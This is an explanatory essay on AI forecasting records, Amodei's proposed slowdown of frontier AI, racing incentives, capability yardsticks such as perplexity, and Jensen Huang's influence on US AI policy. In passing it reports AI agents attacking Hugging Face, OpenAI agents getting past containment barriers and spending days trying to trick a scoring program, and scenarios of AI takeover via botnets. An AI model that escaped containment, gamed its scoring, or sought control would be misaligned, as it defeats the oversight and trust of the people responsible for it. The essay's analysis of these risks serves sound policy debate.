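Like Hinton with the radiologists, Huang saw that a technology worked and expected it to spread sooner than it did. Audi did not sell the car he promised for 2020. His looser forecast came true only near Phoenix, where Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, and driverless cars were still far from common in 2021. He has also changed his mind in public. Two months after his remark about quantum computers, he invited executives from that industry to an Nvidia conference to explain why he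 was wrong.

Huang seems to accept that people will judge him. "When I'm wrong, pretty much everybody sees it," he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Jensen Huang*, notes on the interview. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, even thezvi, a critic who accuses him of self-serving arguments, says he has generally avoided "absurd predictions".

Five of these forecasts, three of Hinton's and two of Huang's, had deadlines that have passed, and each man has one clear miss. Five forecasts are far too few to rank them. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses simulations to show that even a contest with 100 questions doesn't reliably identify the better forecaster, because luck affects the scores more than differences in skill do.

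The predictions Huang listed as failures at the summit also included some by other people. One was that half of entry-level jobs would disappear within six to nine months. He may have meant Dario Amodei's warning of May 2025, but Amodei gave a range of one to five years, which doesn't end until 2030.

### Have the pessimists overestimated AI?

Huang could find some support in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five and graded four of them as missed, including Hinton's on radiology. But the site collects the predictions that attract the most attention, and bold predictions with short deadlines often fail.

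Todd (2026) made a wider comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scoring forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

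| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
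| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own two forecasts in the table were more bullish than most people's, but he had given the mathematics result only a 7% chance by December 2027. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on employment or output by now. Hinton's mistake about radiologists fits this pattern of AI gaining abilities quickly but changing jobs slowly.

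Not every group of forecasters underestimated AI progress. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The main exception to this accuracy was a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a very rapid route to superintelligence, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace it described. They later raised this estimate to 75%.

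So Huang can fairly say that some people who worry about AI set their deadlines too early, but the evidence doesn't show a general habit of exaggerating what AI will be able to do, because the more common mistake in Todd's comparison was to expect too little.

### What can a track record show about catastrophe?

Hinton's argument that AI could take over starts from the claim that AI will become far more capable. Todd's results make that claim harder to dismiss, but they don't show whether such an AI would seek control, which is a later step in the argument.

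The radiology forecast is relevant to a later step. Hinton assumed that once AI could do the work, hospitals would soon hand it over, and they didn't. If armies and power companies are equally slow to hand work over, it will be harder for an AI system to gain control of anything important. This is a better use of the radiology example than Huang's, but it is limited because hospitals choose whether to buy software, and a system trying to take control might not wait for permission.

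In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI well above the superforecasters' estimate. The tournament offers a direct test of whether accuracy on short-term questions can be used to judge such estimates. Forecasting Research's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of its 172 questions to be settled. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists had given 24.6%.

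Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on existential risk. These results therefore don't show that the superforecasters also underestimated the risk of extinction.

The passage of time without a catastrophe will also provide little evidence about who is right. Suppose someone thinks Hinton's estimate of a 20% risk over 30 years and Huang's estimate of zero are equally likely to be right. If the risk is spread evenly, Hinton's estimate implies a 96.9% chance of reaching the end of 2030 without a catastrophe, and Huang's implies 100%. If no catastrophe happens by then, this person's confidence in Huang's estimate should rise from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.969), or about 51%.

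A catastrophe would prove Huang wrong, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to check his forecast. A person who always puts the risk of extinction at zero will therefore have a perfect record for as long as anyone can check it.

Researchers can score forecasts of smaller events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends contests on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but warns that nobody yet knows how well skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones. Hinton and Huang could each forecast how many times AI agents will break out of a test environment in 2027. Huang presumably expects engineers to reduce the number, while Hinton has given reasons to expect it to rise. They would have a result within about a year.

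## What slowdown does Hinton support, and could it work?

In September 2026 Hinton backed a plan for slowing AI down that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just proposed. Hinton has not published a plan of his own. In October he signed a letter with narrower demands, and a year earlier he had signed a statement that went further than Amodei does.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Jacob Coxon gave his warning on 8 September as he publicly resigned from Anthropic. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*). Four days later he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed.

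One is that AI has been improving far faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly through recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks this could happen too fast for people to understand and control the results.

The other is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal, but he thinks more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a smaller disaster than the AI catastrophe Hinton has in mind, because people could presumably rebuild the internet. But Amodei expects the damage to grow from there if AI gets more powerful without better safeguards.

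He also explains why he did not support a slowdown in 2023, when many researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and used that time well.

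The case for the plan depends on that belief, which Amodei doesn't quantify. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a fair criticism of both Hinton's figure and Huang's, since neither says what he assumes people will do. Amodei adds that the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, an extra two years might not be nearly enough.

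### The three steps

Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

The first step is for every frontier AI company to let third-party evaluators work inside it permanently, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators.

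Unlike Huang's advice not to ship unsafe products, this would cover incidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. It would also give outsiders information that companies now choose whether to disclose. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

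Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes his proposal look stronger than it is. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. An evaluator whom a company has invited in can report a broken promise, but the company may do nothing except put up with the publicity.

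Amodei's next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models. Wood reports that they would need government help, including antitrust waivers. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers usually lose when they do. A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to release better models more slowly could look like such an agreement, even if its purpose was safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working together could attract regulators' attention.

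Some critics do not believe the companies need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse". A broad exemption could do harm, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their models could easily go on to discuss prices. Regulators could reduce that danger by limiting the exemption to specified safety rules, publishing the agreement and giving it an end date.

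The last step is for the United States and other democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei acknowledges that it would be difficult to check whether those governments complied. In the second essay he names China and says the United States should keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates.

### What Hinton endorsed

Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that Amodei's warning was sensible. According to Wood, he said most experts now expect AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade, nobody knows whether people can keep such systems under control, and it would be foolish to build them before solving that problem. About a week later, he told NDTV that development should slow down. He isn't reported to have discussed the three steps of Amodei's plan in either interview, so he supports its direction but not necessarily its details.

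His condition is also stricter than Amodei's. In October 2025 Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. CyberScoop lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, among the other signatories.

Amodei, by contrast, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. While the evidence remains as unclear as it is now, he would therefore let companies continue, more slowly, whereas Hinton would not let anyone build superintelligence until they had shown that control was possible.

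The two positions are compatible for now. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence can support a slowdown to allow more time for safety research before companies can build it. The positions would conflict if that time ran out before anyone had found a reliable way to control superintelligence.

### Support from rival companies

Several of Amodei's competitors agreed with him within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok chatbot, posted "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the right path.

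Of these replies, only Altman's included a commitment, and it concerned evaluators, not speed. A company that has not yet slowed down gives up little by agreeing in principle that everyone should. But the replies do affect the plan's chances, since an agreement among the leading companies would be hopeless if their chief executives rejected the idea.

Yann LeCun thought the proposal deserved mockery. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes him recalling that Amodei had considered GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, too dangerous to release openly. GPT-2 could write a few plausible paragraphs and is harmless by today's standards. LeCun's point is therefore a reasonable one about Amodei's judgement in 2019, but it is little evidence about the danger of agents that have already broken into another company.

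### The October letter

On 13 October, the day *The Guardian* published his reply to Huang, Hinton joined Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists in signing an open letter about AI models that can hack. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) conveys the main warning in its headline. The signatories made several demands:

- They want an international body to set containment standards for such models and to record failures of containment, as Constantin reports.
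- They want companies to cut these models off from the internet by default, according to Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*.
- They want breaches made public, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

These are demands for better containment. A company could meet all of them and still improve its models just as quickly, so the letter is not evidence that 400 scientists support Amodei's slowdown. The letter's position is closer to Huang's view that containment is an engineering problem, although Huang sees no need for new regulation.

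The new body's powers would matter a great deal. Constantin describes it as setting standards, whereas Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes it as enforcing them. Karpf raises the same distinction about evaluators.

Cutting a model off from the internet is a sensible default, but it is difficult because a model that is good at hacking may also be good at getting past the barrier, as OpenAI's agents were in July. A public record of failures would therefore be useful, because other companies could learn which barriers had failed.

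### Huang's case for speed

Amodei and Huang appeared at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, on 15 September. Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown and said he would talk to the rest of the industry about the steps Anthropic could not take alone. Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can." He argued that companies should hold back products until they know the products are safe, without asking the government to step in.

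At the All-In Summit the day before, Huang had said that panic about AI creates a false choice between speed and safety. Amodei's own reasoning partly supports this. If people could learn little about controlling today's models from studying those of 2023, then three years of rapid progress made useful safety research possible. Better AI can also help researchers find faults in other AI.

But speed and safety do conflict when safety work takes time. Suppose researchers take a year to understand and fix a new kind of fault, while companies produce a new generation of models every six months. By the time the fix is ready, the models will be two generations further on, and the fix may no longer work. If companies produced one generation a year, the fix would be only one generation late.

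Huang would presumably reply that companies should spend more on evaluation, so that the fix takes six months instead of a year. This would be the better solution if more staff and computing power could speed up the work enough, but it would fail if some of the work has to happen in sequence, such as watching how agents behave over months of real use. A company could find out by recording how long each serious fault takes to diagnose and whether that time falls as its safety budget grows.

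### Why companies keep racing

AI companies may be unable to slow down even if they would all prefer to. An example with two developers, A and B, and invented numbers shows why.

Companies A and B share a market worth 10. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each company that races also increases the risk of disaster, which reduces both companies' payoffs by 2, so each loses 4 if both race. The table shows the payoffs after these losses.

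| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing down. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 5 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

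The result depends on how dangerous racing is. By racing, a company gains 3 in sales and suffers 2 in added danger, so it races and ignores the further 2 it imposes on its rival. If it suffered more than 3 in added danger, it would slow down even if its rival didn't. If racing added no danger, as Huang suggests with his figure of zero, the companies would gain nothing by slowing down together. The dilemma arises between these cases, when both companies would be better off slowing down together but each does better by racing.

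Anthropic has similarly said that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it considers missing. Downes (2026) quotes this passage in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has also said it expects it would slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

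Verification matters because it lets each company make its choice depend on the other's. A can promise to go slowly as long as evaluators confirm that B is doing the same. B then has to choose between getting 5 if both slow down and 1 if both race.

B could still cheat. Suppose the table describes one year and the agreement is meant to last five. If B keeps to the agreement, it gets 25 in total. If B secretly races and evaluators notice after a year, it gets 6 in that year and 1 in each of the other four, a total of 10. B gains from cheating only if it can hide the cheating for more than four of the five years.

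This calculation no longer holds if a short head start is very valuable. With recursive self-improvement, a company that raced secretly for a year might get so far ahead that its rival could never catch up. If that year were worth 30 to B instead of 6, B would cheat even if it expected to be caught. Evaluators would then have to notice the cheating within weeks, which is a good reason to have them inside the company. They would also need to know about all of its projects, including any it tried to hide.

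The other remedy is a penalty for racing. In the original table, any fine above 1 makes slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, sets out progressively stronger schemes, from voluntary pauses under public pressure, through an agreement among developers and a shared auditor, to a legal duty to test models and pause if dangerous capabilities appear. Only the legal version doesn't rely on every developer choosing to join.

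In July 2026, before Amodei's essay, some staff at AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

### Would a slowdown help China?

Trump objects that American companies could slow down but Chinese ones would not. When he phoned Huang at the All-In Summit, he called the campaign for a slowdown political or a Chinese scheme, according to The Straits Times. He also said a slowdown would only benefit China, according to *The Guardian*, as quoted by Slashdot. Nair (2026), in *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'*, gives a milder version, that it could benefit China, which is much easier to defend.

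Amodei shares the underlying worry. He says that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, and Anthropic has published a scenario in which Chinese companies use American computing power to overtake the United States. He disagrees with Trump about whether the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety.

If American companies slow down while Chinese companies keep going at full speed, the time they gain for safety work before the Chinese catch up equals their lead, however much they slow down. Suppose the lead is eight months. If the Americans drop to half speed, the Chinese catch up after 16 months. The Americans make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain eight months for safety work. If they drop to three-quarters speed, the Chinese catch up after 32 months. The Americans make 24 months' worth of progress in that time, so they again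 gain eight months.

So if Amodei wants an extra year or two without losing the American lead, the lead must be longer than that or China must slow down too. This explains why he combines a slowdown with export controls, which are meant to slow China by denying it chips. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to hold China back and that the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

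The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Companies that are behind can copy methods from the leaders and learn from their models. If Chinese companies do a lot of this, an American slowdown would slow them too.

Trump's objection also treats AI as a contest that one country wins. That is reasonable for military or commercial advantage, but an AI takeover would be a defeat for both the United States and China, and the Chinese government has no more reason than the American one to want it. Fortune reports that some experts favour an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, in which both sides accept limits and can check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union made such agreements while they were enemies, which is encouraging. Inspectors could check those limits by counting missiles, but counting data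 centres would not show whether someone had found a way to train a better model with the same equipment.

In his second essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, but it would help each government find out about the other's accidents.

### Choosing something to measure

A limit on AI progress requires a way to measure that progress. One of the five principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On the same day, 30 November, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed a limit on capability. They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only when they have shown that their safeguards are adequate, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much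 smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

OpenAI's stated position is therefore closer to Hinton's than Amodei's speed limit is. A limit on ability could prevent superintelligence altogether if nobody ever produced adequate safeguards, whereas a speed limit only delays it. The effect of a limit on ability would depend heavily on who decided which safeguards were adequate.

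OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models work with fragments of words.) For a passage of N words:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

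Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first word, p₂ is the probability it gave the second, and so on. If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every word a probability of 1 would score 1.

Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that any company can calculate without a panel of judges. It also keeps changing gradually even after models score 100% on an exam and the exam stops being informative. An outside evaluator could check it quickly using text that the company had never seen.

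Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is strong, because predicting text is a poor guide to how an AI compares with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted text better than humans did, but those models could not have run a hacking campaign or done an office worker's job. A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability would therefore need another measure of human ability.

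A company could easily game this measure. It could alter its model to move half of the probability at every word to a large number of nonsense words. The probability of each real word would halve, so the perplexity would double and the model would appear much weaker. But the ranking of the real words would stay the same, so a user who always takes the most probable word would get the same answers as before. An evaluator who saw only the published score would not notice the change, though one inside the company might.

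The last objection is that a company could follow the rule honestly and still keep improving its model after reaching the perplexity limit. It could use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. This can make the model a much better programmer without making it any better at predicting text. Under the limit, companies might rely more heavily on rewarding models for high scores, and in July OpenAI's agents spent days trying to trick a scoring program.

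A mixture of measures, such as perplexity, hacking tests and the length of the tasks a model can finish alone, would be harder to game. The companies would also have more to argue about, since each would prefer the measures on which its own models looked least advanced. Until they agree, an evaluator inside a company could report that an agent had escaped, but would have no shared standard for judging whether the company was going too fast.

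## Does Huang's access to Trump shape US AI policy?

Hinton's remark that Huang "has Trump's ears" could mean that Huang has easy access to the president, that the two men agree about AI, or that Huang's conversations with Trump have changed US policy. The last possibility should worry Hinton most, since a president who already disliked regulation would oppose a slowdown whether or not he knew Huang.

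Measuring influence requires a comparison with something that didn't happen:

influence = chance of a policy with Huang's advice − chance of the same policy without it

Huang's influence on a decision is how much he changes its likelihood, however often he and Trump speak. To use invented numbers, if Trump had a 95% chance of rejecting a slowdown before hearing from Huang and a 98% chance afterwards, Huang's influence would be 3 percentage points. If Huang raised the chance of a chip sale from 30% to 80%, his influence on that decision would be 50 points. Nobody can observe what Trump would have done without Huang, but Trump's earlier decisions and the advice he got from others give some idea. A reversal soon after a meeting with Huang is better evidence of influence than a decision Trump was already likely to make.

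### Night-time calls and a call on stage

Huang first met Trump on 31 January 2025, just after cheap and powerful Chinese models shook the American industry, according to *Trump’s Big Bet on Jensen Huang* (Spiering, 2026). People familiar with the meeting told Spiering that Huang and David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI, were among the first technology leaders to offer him a plan for competing with China. The two men wanted the government to remove obstacles to faster development.

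Boak traces the friendship to a dinner later that year at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Huang was nearby to collect an award, and he remembers Trump asking a lot of questions. He told Boak that Trump has only ever talked to him, including in their night-time calls, about creating jobs, reviving American industry, protecting national security and "winning". If that is right, Trump does not usually call him to discuss AI takeover.

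Hinton was clearly right that Huang has access to Trump. By September 2026 the two had appeared together in public six times during Trump's second term, including on trips to Saudi Arabia, Britain and China, according to The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026). On the way to China, Trump had Air Force One stop in Alaska to pick Huang up. On 8 October Trump presented Huang with the National Medal of Science, as a photograph in Combs's *Trump says Jensen Huang deserves 'second chance'* (2026) shows.

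Huang also agreed with Trump in their call at the All-In Summit on 14 September, backing the president's dismissal of AI dangers as a hoax, The Straits Times reported. In *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, Scribner (2026) quotes Huang telling Trump that every industry, company and state would win in the AI race.

The call is weaker evidence of influence. Trump did most of the persuading, and he went further than Huang usually does. Huang's remarks at the summit were milder and included qualifications, such as his advice to "pause or pace". If Trump had simply been repeating Huang's advice, he would probably have included some of those qualifications, though he may have kept only the part he liked.

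### Seven decisions

The table lists the main federal decisions on which Huang's position is known. The H20, H200 and Blackwell are Nvidia chips, in increasing order of power.

| Decision | Policy before | What Huang wanted | Contact with Trump | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales to China, April 2025 | Allowed | No new limits | Mar-a-Lago dinner, days earlier | Stopped |
| H20 sales to China, July–August 2025 | Stopped | Sales to resume | White House meetings | Allowed, for 15% of revenue |
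| Blackwell sales to China, autumn 2025 | Not allowed | Permission to sell a version | Trip to Britain | Still not allowed |
| H200 sales to China, December 2025 | Not allowed | Permission to sell | Meeting on 3 December | Allowed, for a 25% fee |
| State AI laws, December 2025 | States free to regulate | One federal standard | Same meeting | Executive order against state laws |
| Controls on frontier models, June 2026 | Light regulation | Rules aimed at specific risks | Trip to China | Export controls on Anthropic's models, voluntary screening |
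| Slowdown, September 2026 | No speed limit | No speed limit | Call on 14 September, lunch on 29 September | Voluntary accord, no speed limit |

Huang got most of what he wanted in four of the seven cases. This count is a poor measure of his influence, because Trump might have made some of those decisions anyway. Chip exports are the best test because Trump changed his mind about them.

### Selling chips to China

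The United States has barred Nvidia's best AI chips from China since 2022, so Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to stay within the rules. Huang's dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago did not prevent the administration from restricting that chip too. In April 2025, days after the dinner, the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and the company warned investors of about $5.5 billion in charges.

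Three months later the administration reversed the policy. Huang met Trump at the White House in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences. In August, Trump said he had asked for 20% of the revenue and Huang had talked him down to 15%. So Huang almost certainly influenced the size of the fee. He probably influenced the reversal too, because the administration was undoing its own recent decision. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the sales to a trade agreement under which China would supply rare-earth magnets, so Trump had a separate reason to allow the sales.

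The H200 decision followed a similar course. Huang met Trump on 3 December 2025 and said afterwards they had talked about export controls, but gave no details. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025) notes that officials had discussed allowing H200 sales to China before this meeting. Five days after the meeting, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to Chinese customers for a 25% fee. Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chip.

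Trump's announcement came hours after the Justice Department revealed a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips into China. The department was still treating these chips as too dangerous to export on the day Trump allowed their sale, so his whole administration was not behind the decision. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), senators called the decision a significant departure from longstanding bipartisan policy.

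Competition with China is often given as the reason for Trump's AI policy. It explains his opposition to a slowdown well, but does not by itself explain why he would sell China better chips. For that he needed another argument, which Huang has made for years: if Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they will develop their own, whereas selling them slightly older ones keeps them dependent on American technology. The first principle in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is to build the world's AI infrastructure on American technology. Sacks made a similar argument, so Trump could have got the idea from him, but it is hard to see how the H200 decision would have happened without one of them.

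Huang may also have influenced officials through what he told them about smuggling. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials and affected their decision to grant licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Their request does not establish that he misled anyone. If his remarks did affect the licences, his expertise as a supplier may have mattered as much as his friendship with Trump.

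Huang's influence on exports has limits. Trump said in November 2025 that he would keep the most advanced chips for the United States, and the White House still described that as its policy a year later. According to Axios, the Commerce Department was investigating possible illegal exports of Blackwell chips in July 2026. Chinese regulators also limited what Huang gained from his successes by later blocking most H200 purchases. He had told reporters after the December meeting that he had "no clue" whether Beijing would accept the chips.

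### State laws and the technology lobby

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law, and Congress had refused to block these laws. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have banned their enforcement for ten years.

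Trump would very likely have signed much the same order if Huang had not visited Washington. Huang supported a single federal standard, and on the day he met Trump in December, he told reporters that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. But Trump had already called for one federal standard in July, and Sacks was pushing for the order. OpenAI, Google, Meta and large technology investors also wanted relief from state laws. Fortune (2025) describes Huang's visit as part of a wider effort by technology executives to get favourable federal policies.

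Hinton's earlier complaint about the technology lobby is more relevant here than his remark to NDTV. In the same CNN interview, reported by The Daily Beast, he called Trump's efforts to prevent regulation crazy. He said the very least the government could do was make big companies test their chatbots properly before release, for example to check that they don't encourage children to kill themselves. He suspected that executives were thinking about money, but said they might also believe AI would do a lot of good.

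By September 2026 Hinton had named Huang, which makes his criticism more memorable and, on chip exports, more accurate. But the criticism is too narrow on state laws, because several of the companies that wanted Trump's help are run by people who, unlike Huang, now say they want AI to slow down.

### Did Huang turn Trump against a slowdown?

Trump opposed restrictions on AI before he had met Huang as president. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and eleven days before the meeting Spiering describes, he revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A former Trump official also told Spiering that Trump was one of the first politicians to realise that AI would drive the economy, though a former official has reasons to flatter Trump.

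For a while in 2026, US AI policy moved away from what Huang wanted. In June the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and the company responded by closing all public access to them. Trump also signed an order under which the government would screen new models before release if their developers agreed. Huang told Boak that national security should come first but that officials had to be "very specific" about the risk before imposing export controls. When Axios asked him in July whether he feared the administration might overcorrect, he said yes, which suggests that he does not control its policy.

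Huang and Trump don't seem to discuss every AI policy. Trump had suggested that the government might own shares in AI companies so that the public would benefit from their growth. Huang was sceptical and told Boak that he hadn't discussed the idea with the administration.

When people called for a slowdown in September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president with a high IQ. On 29 September he held a lunch for technology executives at the White House. Huang sat on his right (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Elon Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's essay, sat on his left, and Amodei also attended. So people who disagreed with Huang had access to the president that day too.

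The lunch produced a voluntary accord in which companies promised to put robust internal controls in place, have an independent external auditor check them, and set up a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, found its scope and enforcement unclear on the day he announced it. The text Trump later posted left open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

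Accounts differ on whether Huang signed the accord. Rugaber and colleagues list him among the signatories, but *트럼프, AI 기업 수장과 오찬...'백악관 SI 협약' 서명* (정, 2026), a report on the South Korean site iNews24, omits him from its list of the signatures on the document. Whether he signed makes little practical difference, since the accord is mainly about companies that build frontier models.

The accord suits Huang quite well. It leaves companies to police themselves, and 정 reports that Trump saw no need for much more federal regulation because the Justice Department and the FBI were already enforcing existing law. Huang had made a similar argument to Ezra Klein in the podcast released six days earlier. But the accord also gives Amodei a weak version of his first step, outside scrutiny of AI companies, only two weeks after Trump had dismissed the warnings as a hoax. Huang also supports third-party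 evaluators, so we can't tell from the accord whether Trump was listening to him or to Amodei.

Other executives were also telling Trump not to worry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down fears of runaway AI, according to an earlier version of the Associated Press story *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026). Trump himself described AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. He would therefore probably have rejected a mandatory slowdown even if he had never met Huang. Huang may have made him more confident in rejecting one, because the warnings of several AI companies are easier to ignore when the man who sells them their chips says there is nothing to fear. Samuel Hammond, an AI policy specialist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks Trump likes Huang because Trump "loves winners" and Huang is good at speaking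 his language.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang's access to Trump appears to have influenced US policy on AI chip exports. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Huang met Trump in July, and days later Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Trump said in August that he had asked for 20% of the revenue from those sales and that Huang had negotiated it down to 15%. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US taking 25%. The timing doesn't prove that Huang caused these decisions, but Trump's account of the negotiation shows that Huang dealt with him directly on the terms.

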